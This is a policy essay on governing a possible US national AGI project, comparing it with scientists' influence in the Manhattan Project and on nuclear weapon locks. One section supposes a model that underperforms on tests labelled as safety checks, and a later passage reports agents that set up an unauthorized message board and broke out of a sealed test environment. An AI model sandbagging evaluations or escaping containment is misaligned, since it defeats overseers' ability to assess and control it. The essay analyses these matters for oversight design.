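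Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and that the project should not proceed without one. She concludes that pauses, which would delay AGI, are likely to be necessary. A president who launched a project to beat China would find such rules hard to accept.

### A board whose votes bind the project

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create the Board by statute and give it power to approve or forbid either training a large model at a new level of computing power or using a finished model for specified kinds of research. The Board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. Its members would be civilians with technical expertise. They would judge only whether a step was safe, and others would decide about using AI against foreign rivals.

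The rules for appointing members come from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints and the Senate confirms up to five members, who must by law be respected experts in nuclear safety. No more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department must respond to the board's recommendations but doesn't have to follow them, so Hastings-Woodhouse uses the NRC as the model for binding power. Its five commissioners set policies that reactor operators must obey.

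Choosing the members would be harder than in nuclear safety, because people disagree about who counts as an AI safety expert. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic concepts of catastrophic risk. She would therefore recruit people who have studied those risks, for example from METR, Redwood Research or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models. Outside advisers would then hold some of the most powerful positions in the project. However, in the same survey, experts who knew the concepts also worried more about the risks, so a hostile administration could call the selection biased. She also doesn't say when a president could dismiss a member, which matters because the board wouldn't be very independent if the president could dismiss its members at will.

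### Auditors and risk forecasters

Two teams would monitor the project between Board votes. Internal auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. They could resemble Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job is to show how the company's own alignment methods could fail.

The auditors would get their legal powers from the Inspector General Act of 1978, which lets inspectors general obtain agency records, issue subpoenas and investigate whistleblowers' disclosures. Few existing inspectors understand AI, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like those who monitored Afghan reconstruction and the Troubled Asset Relief Program. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the public sees a redacted version within 60 days. A similar rule would regularly give outsiders some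 information about a secret project.

At every checkpoint, the risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of each bad outcome if work continued. It would have no part in deciding how to respond. In 1983 the National Research Council distinguished measuring a risk from managing it, but it feared that separate staffs would stop talking to each other, so it did not recommend them. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the two groups because rivalry with China could tempt managers to lower the estimates, and would have them meet weekly. The estimates would still be unreliable, since there is no established way to forecast an AI catastrophe.

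### China, verification and automated research

The Geopolitics Division would track Chinese progress towards AGI and plan for crises. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests placing it in the Defense Department, on the model of the Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military trends. She does not call for a new statute. The division would be separate from the people building AGI, who could exaggerate China's progress to justify moving faster if they did the tracking themselves. If the military ran the project, though, the division and the builders would both answer to the defense secretary.

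The division would write plans as detailed as the one the United States kept for nuclear war between 1961 and 2003. The plans would cover an American pause, a threat of attack by a nuclear-armed state, a Chinese AGI, the theft of a model's weights, and an attempted power grab by people inside the project. Under the plan for a pause, Washington would tell Beijing that it had stopped, ideally provide verifiable evidence of the dangerous capability, and propose a treaty.

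A treaty would require a way to check compliance, and the verification project would develop one. A forbidden training run leaves no physical trace in a data centre, unlike uranium enrichment, which inspectors can measure. Researchers might therefore build controls into the chips, so that a chip worked only with a valid licence or could not join a large cluster. Hastings-Woodhouse would put this work in an Energy Department laboratory such as Sandia, outside the secret part of the project. The government could use the Defense Production Act to make the chip designer Nvidia prioritise the contract. The precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for monitoring nuclear explosions.

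The last feature is a plan for automated research, which the safety teams would write and the Board would approve. It would limit how much authority staff could give to AI systems doing research and how much those systems could speed up the project. A thirtyfold speed-up might require at least thirty times as many hours of human review. The plan would also list safety experiments for AI systems to work on. Hastings-Woodhouse offers no government precedent for any of this.

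This plan has become more urgent as researchers have come to rely on AI agents. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at the company's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. A project that took over such a workforce would depend on AI agents for its research from the start.

### A model that appears to deceive its testers

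Suppose a researcher gives the model the same hacking problems in two forms halfway through a training run. The model fails most of them when the researcher labels them a safety test, but solves most of them when they look like ordinary work. It may be hiding its abilities, or the labels may have confused it.

The next step depends on the list of capabilities that staff must report. If the list includes deception and defines it in a way that covers this result, the team must report the result to the Board, the auditors, the risk monitors and the executive branch. If the definition is vague, the researcher's manager can call the result a quirk of the test and wait for more data.

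The researcher doesn't need the manager's agreement to call the point of contact, who halts the run. Within about an hour, the audit and risk teams receive a written justification. If they find it credible, it goes to the Board and a senior official a few hours later. If not, they could let training resume, and the researcher could then turn to the dissent panel. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say whether the run would stay paused while the panel deliberated. An emergency message would be quicker, but if the new system copied CRITIC closely, the NSA would have to agree to send it.

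If the warning does reach the Board, the technical team will probably want to fix the problem by training the model until it performs equally well on both versions. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against hasty repairs of this kind, which can reinforce the behaviour they are meant to remove. The model might learn to recognize the researcher's test and keep underperforming on other tests, which the auditors would have to spot.

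To restart, the team must persuade a supermajority of the Board that training is safe. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, four members would have to agree, so two could keep the run stopped. Putting the burden of proof on the team is especially useful in a case like this, because evidence about a deceptive model will often be ambiguous, and under these rules ambiguous evidence makes the run more likely to stay paused.

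Under this design, the president could order a halt but not a restart. A president could still get a restart by filling Board vacancies with more sympathetic members, or by persuading Congress to change the law during a panic about China. Rules that exist only as project policy would be easier to remove. If a national project came under the waiver policy in Hegseth's memo, which exempts only statutory requirements, the Board's vote would remain in force, but a junior researcher's right to stop a run would remain only if Congress had also written it into law.

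### Two other advance plans

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published a plan that begins earlier, while the US government is still deciding what to do. The plan appears in Marsh's guest post *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, which most of the group's staff tentatively endorse. Marsh sorts possible futures into four plans. Plan A is an international agreement, mainly between the United States and China, to slow the transition to superintelligence. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year, sabotages uncooperative rivals, and uses the lead for alignment research. In Plan C, companies race, but the leading ones care somewhat about alignment. In Plan D, the leading company doesn't care about alignment.

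Hastings-Woodhouse thanks Marsh for comments on her draft. He thinks Plans C and D are the most likely and Plan A is by far the safest. A national project would normally belong to Plan B. He doubts that an American project could solve alignment, especially under leaders who didn't treat it as a priority. He would prefer a two-year joint committee of Congress that could subpoena the heads of AI companies, and a registry of advanced chips' locations and owners. He also wants a ready-made way to convert data centres so they can run approved models but not train new ones. Installing and checking the equipment for this would take a few thousand vetted people.

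Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) had more official experience to draw on in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*. Philip Zelikow is a former diplomat, and his co-authors include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. They compared AGI to a mountain summit and declined to say whether governments should push for it. They urged governments to start at once on a "base camp", a joint effort by the United States, Britain and perhaps other allies to find out what the most dangerous AI systems could do and to prepare countermeasures. Private companies would do most of the work, some of which would be dangerous because evaluators would have to train models to do harm in order to study them.

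The base camp would give governments their own experts on dangerous AI, and a national project's Board would need such experts too. But Zelikow and his co-authors thought mainly about enemies, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's rules are meant to restrain the project itself.

### Whether planning for a project helps to start one

A critic could say that this preparation is harmful because it makes a national project easier to imagine, and therefore more likely, and because China would respond to such a project. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, made the most systematic case that such a project would be self-defeating. For the sake of argument, they assume, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

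On those assumptions, an American project threatens China's survival because it might neutralize China's nuclear deterrent, so Beijing has reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. Beijing might hold back if it didn't understand the stakes, but then the United States would have nobody to race. China would notice the project because the buildings and power lines would be too large to hide. If Beijing held back because it expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. China could erase the American lead by stealing the models, and protecting them from theft would make an attack more tempting. Katzke and Futerman add that losing control of such a powerful system would be catastrophic, and that even a controlled one could let a few officials dominate the United States.

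They conclude that each country would prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one that trusted it gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did, but their explanation makes the intended order clear.) If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

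10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Very imperfect verification could provide that much confidence.

The result depends heavily on what leaders think winning alone is worth. If they value it at 9 instead of 2, they need to be more than 50% sure that the rival will hold back, and at 10 or above no amount of trust is enough. Katzke and Futerman think the value is low because the winner might lose control of its AI or its democracy. An official who believes engineers will solve alignment in time would put it much higher. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also used a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

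Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, viewed the project similarly but proposed a different remedy. They imagined the government using the Defense Production Act to send chips to a desert compound, which satellites would easily find and missiles could hit. They expected rivals to start by spying and covertly sabotaging training runs, then move to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres if necessary. They hoped the threat of sabotage would deter every country from trying to monopolize superintelligence, much as the threat of retaliation has deterred nuclear war. Relying on this threat is risky, because each government would have to judge from intelligence reports whether a rival's project had become dangerous enough to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end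 in war.

There is little evidence about how China would react. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China asking, among other things, what might make the country take AGI more seriously. Most people told him they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile, state-led American project would do it fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance. This is an informed guess from private conversations, but it fits the theory and suggests that a high-profile announcement could reduce the US lead.

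There is better evidence that outsiders can encourage Washington to race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations appears to have shaped the Biden administration's belief that the United States had to keep China from reaching AGI first. It names Schmidt, the Special Competitive Studies Project, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Schmidt co-wrote a warning against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, but he had apparently helped create the mood in which people proposed one.

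The objection is therefore strong against people who campaign for a project or publicly describe AI as a race with China, but much weaker against a set of pause rules. Even a congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project didn't produce one, so a research fellow's safety report is unlikely to. If anything, Beijing might find an American project less alarming if an independent board could stop it, provided Beijing could verify that the project obeyed. The greater danger is that a government could cite Hastings-Woodhouse's design as proof that centralization can be safe, and then leave out the Board.

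### Measures that help without a project

Advisers can avoid much of this problem by working first on measures that would be useful whoever builds AGI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded with 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A companion post, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, sets five tests for a proposal. It should target only work that could do serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appear. It also shouldn't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

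Several of their recommendations overlap with Hastings-Woodhouse's features. They support a bill to protect AI whistleblowers and legislation requiring developers to report serious incidents involving models they use only internally. They would give CAISI at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. They also want intelligence agencies to track Chinese AI more closely. All of this could begin while private companies still build the models, and a later national project would inherit it. The Board and the power to halt a training run would have to wait for a project, or for a law that applied them to companies.

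Even "low-regret" measures can be controversial. Fist and Khan's group also wants to extend the American lead over China, to gain time for safety and leverage in negotiations. Marsh is unsure whether a larger lead would help, because it might persuade China to negotiate but could also make the US less willing to sign an agreement. He has similar doubts about protecting data centres against foreign states, because better security would prevent theft but also make a secret breakthrough harder for others to detect.

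Verification is the work most likely to be useful in every case. A paused American project would need it to check that China had paused too, and companies that agreed to slow down together would need it to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about it because training a superintelligence would probably require data centres large enough to see from space, though they accept that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Zelikow and colleagues are warier of comparisons with arms control, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement. The technology isn't ready either. Fist and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world were working on it.

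## American atomic scientists and their government, 1944 to 1950

The American atomic bomb project began partly because outsiders asked for it. In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany could be building them. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret. The Army eventually ran the work as a secret programme, the Manhattan Project, with a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and a research laboratory in Chicago. Between 1944 and 1950, scientists who had worked on the project made at least four serious attempts to change how the government handled the technology, two of which largely worked.

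### Criticality safety at Oak Ridge

The Oak Ridge plants separated uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the much more common uranium-238. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons. In a small lump, most of these neutrons escape through the surface. Above a certain amount, called the critical mass, enough of them split other nuclei to keep the reaction going. If uranium in a tank goes critical by accident, it gives off a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby, though it doesn't explode like a bomb.

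Uranium-235 has a much smaller critical mass in water, because water slows neutrons down and slow neutrons split it far more easily. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman put the amount needed in water at about a hundredth of what a bomb needed. According to him, the Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and concluded that there was no danger because the Oak Ridge plant would never hold that much. Los Alamos physicists knew about the effect of water, but the Army's policy was to keep Los Alamos information at Los Alamos, and most people at Oak Ridge didn't know what they were making.

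The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the danger at Oak Ridge by chance. He asked to visit because the staff kept mismeasuring uranium-235, and the Army at first refused. When he went, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium nitrate solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way. He asked whether it would explode. His question caused alarm, which the Army took as proof that it shouldn't have let any information in.

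J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to check the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Two Los Alamos groups then calculated how much uranium could safely come together. One group worked on solutions, and Richard Feynman's worked on dry powder in boxes. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. For example, Segrè had noticed boxes piled up in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* identifies the plant as Y-12 and adds that some of its drums held 300 to 3,000 gallons of enriched solution.

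The physical remedy was simple. Cadmium added to the solutions would absorb neutrons, and more space between the boxes would let neutrons escape before they reached more uranium. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to provide these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that people couldn't follow the rules unless they understood them. He also used a threat Oppenheimer had given him for emergencies: Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge's engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations, began redesigning the plants, and had Feynman back a few months later to check the blueprints.

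Feynman told this story for laughs decades later, and it flatters him. *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue* (Callihan, 1985), a letter by a physicist who had run criticality experiments at Oak Ridge, provides a partial check. Callihan was confident that the designers of K-25, another of the plants, had recognized the hazard early and guarded against it as far as they then could. K-25 processed uranium as a gas, so Callihan and Feynman may both be right about different plants. The hazard at Y-12 was real. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution went critical in a drum there and irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived.

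Ignorance wasn't the only cause of such accidents. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (Stratton, 1967) describes 34 accidental surges, which killed eight people. The first two to die, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, were Los Alamos physicists who understood the danger as well as anyone and were assembling material by hand. At Oak Ridge, by contrast, secrecy prevented people from taking precautions that others already knew how to take.

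Secrecy also slowed the work. Feynman took over a group of young Army recruits at Los Alamos who were running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for a lecture on the purpose of the work, they finished nine in three months. The lecture wasn't the only reason, since the group's previous manager had also stopped supervising it, but Feynman thought the lecture had transformed the recruits.

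### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

By 1945, scientists at the Chicago laboratory had less work to do and more time to think about what would follow the bomb. On 11 June, seven of them, including Szilard, wrote to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, in what is known as *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without first demonstrating it in an uninhabited place. They expected other countries to build bombs within years, whatever the United States kept secret. They thought a surprise attack would start an arms race and lose America the trust it needed to negotiate international control.

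James Franck, the committee's chairman, took the report to Washington. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of Stimson's aides falsely told Franck that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago project, attached a note complaining that the report left out the lives that using the bomb would probably save. He also argued that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like. Historians aren't sure that Stimson ever read the report.

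The Franck group's report also came late, after the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, had recommended using it as soon as possible and without warning. The committee's scientific panel consisted of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. These four were the best placed to press the Franck group's case, but one of them had just written a rebuttal of it. In its *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), the panel acknowledged that scientists disagreed, but it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

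The panel wanted the United States to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and to invite suggestions on how to cooperate. On 21 June the Interim Committee accepted the panel's military advice. It reduced the diplomatic advice to a suggestion that Truman mention a new kind of weapon, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Even these advisers, whom officials had chosen, got their way mainly where they agreed with what officials already intended.

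Szilard tried again in July with a petition to Truman, which 70 project scientists signed. They asked him not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels to avoid breaking security rules. Compton passed it to the Army on 24 July, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held it until 1 August. Truman was in Germany at the Potsdam conference and apparently never saw it. The Army bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

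Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". Because the bomb was secret, the Chicago scientists couldn't appeal to Congress or the press. But delivering the report faster would probably not have changed the outcome. The panel had already considered and rejected a demonstration, and the Chicago group had no answer to the argument about saving American lives that would have satisfied wartime officials.

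### The campaign against military control

In October 1945, after Japan's surrender, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the War Department's atomic energy bill in Congress. It would have put research and production under a part-time commission on which military officers could serve, and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill at first, but more junior scientists opposed it because they wanted to exchange results freely again and objected to the Army keeping control in peacetime.

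TIME's *The Atomic Age* described the scientists meeting in private, writing to and visiting members of Congress, and appealing to the press. Some talked of violating the Army's security rules to force a showdown. The House Military Affairs Committee, which had meant to finish its hearings in a day, received so many protests that it began rewriting the bill. The Chicago scientists recruited Edward Levi, a law professor, to attack the bill's attempt to settle how research should be done. In November, scientists from several sites formed what became the Federation of American Scientists.

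Their most useful ally was Brien McMahon, a senator from Connecticut who became chairman of a new special committee on atomic energy. Truman withdrew his support for the Army's bill as opposition grew. After weeks of daily hearings, McMahon introduced a substitute on 20 December. The first version of his bill represented the views of the Manhattan Project scientists, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It called for full-time civilian commissioners and civilian custody of the weapons. Groves objected to both provisions and thought the bill was weak on security.

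The Senate passed an amended bill on 1 June 1946, and Truman signed it on 1 August. Five civilians would run the new Atomic Energy Commission, but the military had won concessions, helped by news in February of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. A committee of officers would follow the commission's military work, and if they objected to a decision, the secretaries of war and the navy could take the dispute to the president. A serving officer would head the commission's weapons division, and the president could order the commission to hand bombs over to the armed forces.

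The scientists had less success on secrecy. The Act made most information about bombs and their materials secret by default, blocked exchanges with other countries and required FBI investigations of people who wanted access. Some had feared that the government would nationalize atomic research, and the Act came close to doing so. Private companies could not commercialize the technology until Congress passed a new Act in 1954 (The National Interest, 2025).

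FAS's *Our History* calls the federation "instrumental" in securing civilian control. The federation is describing its own success, and the scientists had help from legislators with their own reasons to distrust the Army's bill. Still, the bill seems unlikely to have failed without the scientists, because it had the president's support and was moving quickly until the protests began. The American Physical Society quotes the historian Donald Strickland, who called the campaign the first large confrontation between scientists and politicians in American history.

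In July 1945 Szilard had to get his petition to one man through subordinates who disagreed with it, but a few months later he could lobby hundreds of legislators, any of whom could slow the bill down. By then the scientists were also famous, and they could support a rival bill rather than only object.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The 1946 Act also gave scientists a formal way to advise the new commission, through a General Advisory Committee. After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether it should begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. This bomb, known as the "Super", would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite the fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Eight of the committee's nine members, including Oppenheimer as chairman, met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. They heard from the chairman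 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department's counsellor and the commission's intelligence staff.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a determined programme a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Only a full test could settle whether a design worked. Once designers solved the ignition problem, they could make the bomb as powerful as they liked by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. A bomb that an aircraft could carry might be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones and devastate hundreds of square miles.

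All eight opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted the country to commit unconditionally to never building the weapon, which they said might become one "of genocide." They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be adequate for reprisals. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but would have made American restraint conditional on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors because the United States would very probably detect a test.

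The committee opposed the Super, but not nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, it recommended studying ways to produce more bomb material, intensifying work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and pursuing "boosters", which use a little fusion to strengthen an atomic bomb. The military would have got a larger arsenal in exchange for giving up the Super.

The members confirmed their views in December. The commissioners were divided and told Truman that they could not finally resolve the question within the commission, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The Joint Chiefs wanted the weapon, as did McMahon, the champion of civilian control, and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who lobbied hard for it. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen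 bomb.

The committee lost despite having good access. The commission had asked for its advice, and the advice reached the president before he decided. But the committee was asking a government that had just lost its nuclear monopoly to forgo a stronger weapon on trust, and other eminent physicists advised the opposite. Secrecy also hurt the committee's case. It had wanted the government to declassify enough for a public statement, and without one its members couldn't seek support outside the government as the campaigners of 1945 had. Much of their case was also moral and diplomatic, and officials didn't have to defer to physicists on those subjects.

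In Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York judged that the committee's advice had been basically correct. But the committee underestimated the Soviet Union, which it thought might not have the weapon within a decade. The Americans tested theirs in 1952, and Soviet scientists tested a first thermonuclear device in 1953 and a full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1955. This underestimate weakens the case for unconditional restraint more than it weakens Fermi and Rabi's proposal, which no government tried. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, after hearings in which his accusers cited his opposition to the bomb.

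### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues from the example of the Manhattan Project that AI scientists, too, have considerable influence. That follows only if their position is similar to that of the atomic scientists, and critics of nuclear analogies have found several important differences.

The first concerns ownership. Washington started the bomb project and owned its results, whereas the heads of AI companies decide when to release their models and, as Gibbons points out, answer to investors and shareholders. This affects how people hear their warnings. The historian Adam Tooze observed in a 2026 column, which appeared in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for controls on the pace of AI, people immediately suspected them of seeking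 rules that would protect their own businesses. Nobody could have suspected Szilard of that, but an AI researcher who owns shares in an employer may face the same suspicion.

However, ownership matters less to the comparison than it seems. The Manhattan Project also relied on private contractors such as DuPont and Union Carbide, as Poneman (2024) notes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*. And the state would be in charge of a national AI project, so the project's scientists would be much closer to the position of the atomic scientists in 1945 than company researchers are now.

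Expertise is also more widely spread in AI than it was in atomic weapons. In 1945 almost everyone who understood the bomb had worked on it and was bound by the Army's rules. AI know-how slightly behind the best spreads quickly and can be copied indefinitely, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Outside advisers could therefore study similar systems without a clearance and speak freely about them, but they would lack the authority the atomic scientists had as the only people who understood the technology. Even in that small field, Truman could find a physicist like Teller who favoured going faster, so a president could easily find AI experts who did too.

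The commercial difference is probably the hardest for advisers to overcome. The General Advisory Committee could tell the government that the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseeable non-military use, so hospitals and businesses would have lost nothing if the government had given it up. Halting advanced AI would hurt medicine, science and company revenue. Gibbons adds that AI companies depend on distributing their products quickly and widely, which makes it much harder to keep them "safe, secure, and under positive control", the Pentagon's standard for nuclear weapons. A secret state project could guard its model more closely, but ministers and companies would still want to use what it produced.

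The scientists who campaigned in 1945 were explaining a danger that everyone had just seen at Hiroshima, and AI has had no comparable event. A *Foreign Affairs* analysis, which the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg summarized in *Късметът може да изчезне*, argues that recent cases of models escaping their test environments worried Washington but remain remote from most people's lives and haven't yet caused large-scale damage.

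The Oak Ridge episode depends least on these differences, because any secret project can keep a safety fact from the people who need it, whoever owns the plant and whatever it makes. A classified AI project might, for example, hide a model's hacking abilities from the contractors who run its data centre. But at Los Alamos, Feynman could calculate how much uranium was safe in one room, and the laboratory only needed permission to share the answer. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for AI agents. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, as Gibbons describes it, OpenAI confined tens of thousands of agents to a sealed test environment and gave them a task that its designers thought impossible. The agents set up an unauthorized message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and broke out to get what they needed. An adviser who got into a secret AI project might therefore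 have to start by persuading its leaders to pay for the safety research.

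## How outside experts helped put safety devices on nuclear weapons

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb tried to change what the United States built. Other advisers had more success with the narrower aim of changing how nuclear weapons worked. They dealt with both accidental detonation, in which a fire, crash or electrical fault sets off a weapon, and unauthorized use, in which someone who has a weapon fires it without permission.

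Engineers can guard against both accidents and unauthorized use with switches that interrupt the warhead's arming circuit, but the switches should close at different times. A switch that prevents accidents should stay open as long as possible, ideally until the weapon is on its way to the target. A switch that prevents unauthorized use only has to stay open until a genuine order arrives, and commanders want it closed soon afterwards so that the weapon is ready. Sandia, the Atomic Energy Commission's engineering laboratory for nuclear weapons in Albuquerque, kept the two kinds of device separate for this reason, according to Stevens (2001) in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. Stevens spent most of his career at Sandia, so his history is well informed but written from the laboratory's point of view.

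### From a RAND study to a tour of NATO bases

Both problems grew in the late 1950s. The nuclear material for earlier bombs came in a capsule that stayed outside the bomb until shortly before use. From 1957, the United States deployed weapons with this material sealed inside. Around the same time, the Air Force began keeping armed bombers on alert day and night. It didn't tell the commission, which found out only when the older bombs on these aircraft developed faults.

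In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), a study for RAND, Fred Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of environmental sensors, which keep the arming circuit open until they detect conditions that normally occur only in use, such as a missile's acceleration. Iklé had no authority over weapon design, but his work reached people who did. At the Livermore laboratory, John Foster set up a research programme on protecting weapons against deliberate misuse, partly in conjunction with Iklé's work.

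Sandia began with the sensors, and in 1959 it was running a multimillion-dollar programme to fit them to warheads bound for Europe. They were nicknamed "goofproofers" because they protected against mistakes by the people handling the weapons. The Air Force objected, telling a Sandia manager that it had no "goof-off" personnel. Some of Sandia's design teams also resented having to add the sensors.

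A demolition charge stays where soldiers put it, so a sensor has no flight to detect. To prevent accidents, the Sandia engineer Donald Wilkes invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. In 1960 his colleagues Leon Smith and Don Cotter described this work at a routine briefing for Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos.

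At the end of that year, Agnew toured American and allied bases in Europe as scientific adviser to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. By law, the United States had to keep custody of its weapons there, including those meant for allied aircraft and missiles. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, told a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the visitors had found American custody was often only token. Members worried about sabotage, unstable governments and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which rebel officers might seize the weapons. Agnew realized that Wilkes's switch could keep rebels from using seized weapons if Americans held the code.

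The committee had unusual power to promote the idea because it handled the bill that authorized the Atomic Energy Commission's spending and had a legal right to secret information. Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Defense Department to keep the committee fully informed about its atomic activities, including decisions it hadn't yet made. But the Pentagon interpreted this duty narrowly and reported only what it considered "significant".

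An atomic energy commissioner had also been on the tour, and the laboratories soon started developing the device. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) sent its findings to President Kennedy on 15 February, less than four weeks after he took office. Kennedy had just ordered a review of the subject, and the committee wanted the reviewers to have its report right away.

### Wiesner's advice and Kennedy's order

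In 1961, three committees led by military officers or defence officials studied the lock. Some of their studies recommended using no device, on the grounds that guards and other security measures were enough. The armed services also insisted on changing the lock's name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link", which Stevens connects to their dispute with civilians over control of the weapons.

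Sandia could answer some doubts by showing people the device. Smith and Cotter carried about 25 pounds of equipment to Washington for briefings with civilian and military agencies. Stevens thinks Sandia's practice of building hardware before anyone formally requested it was a great advantage. Few organizations combined a think tank's ideas with a contractor's ability to build hardware.

Kennedy also gave commanders who wanted more nuclear weapons in Europe a reason to accept the locks. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted the dispersal of the weapons to allies there until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents.

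In a memo of 29 May 1962, which accompanies the president's order in The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims for a lock, in order of difficulty: to stop a mentally ill individual, to satisfy the legal requirement of American control, to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and to make a weapon useless to a group or state that had seized it. Existing measures met the first aim in part. The last would require weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tampered with them, which engineers hadn't yet developed.

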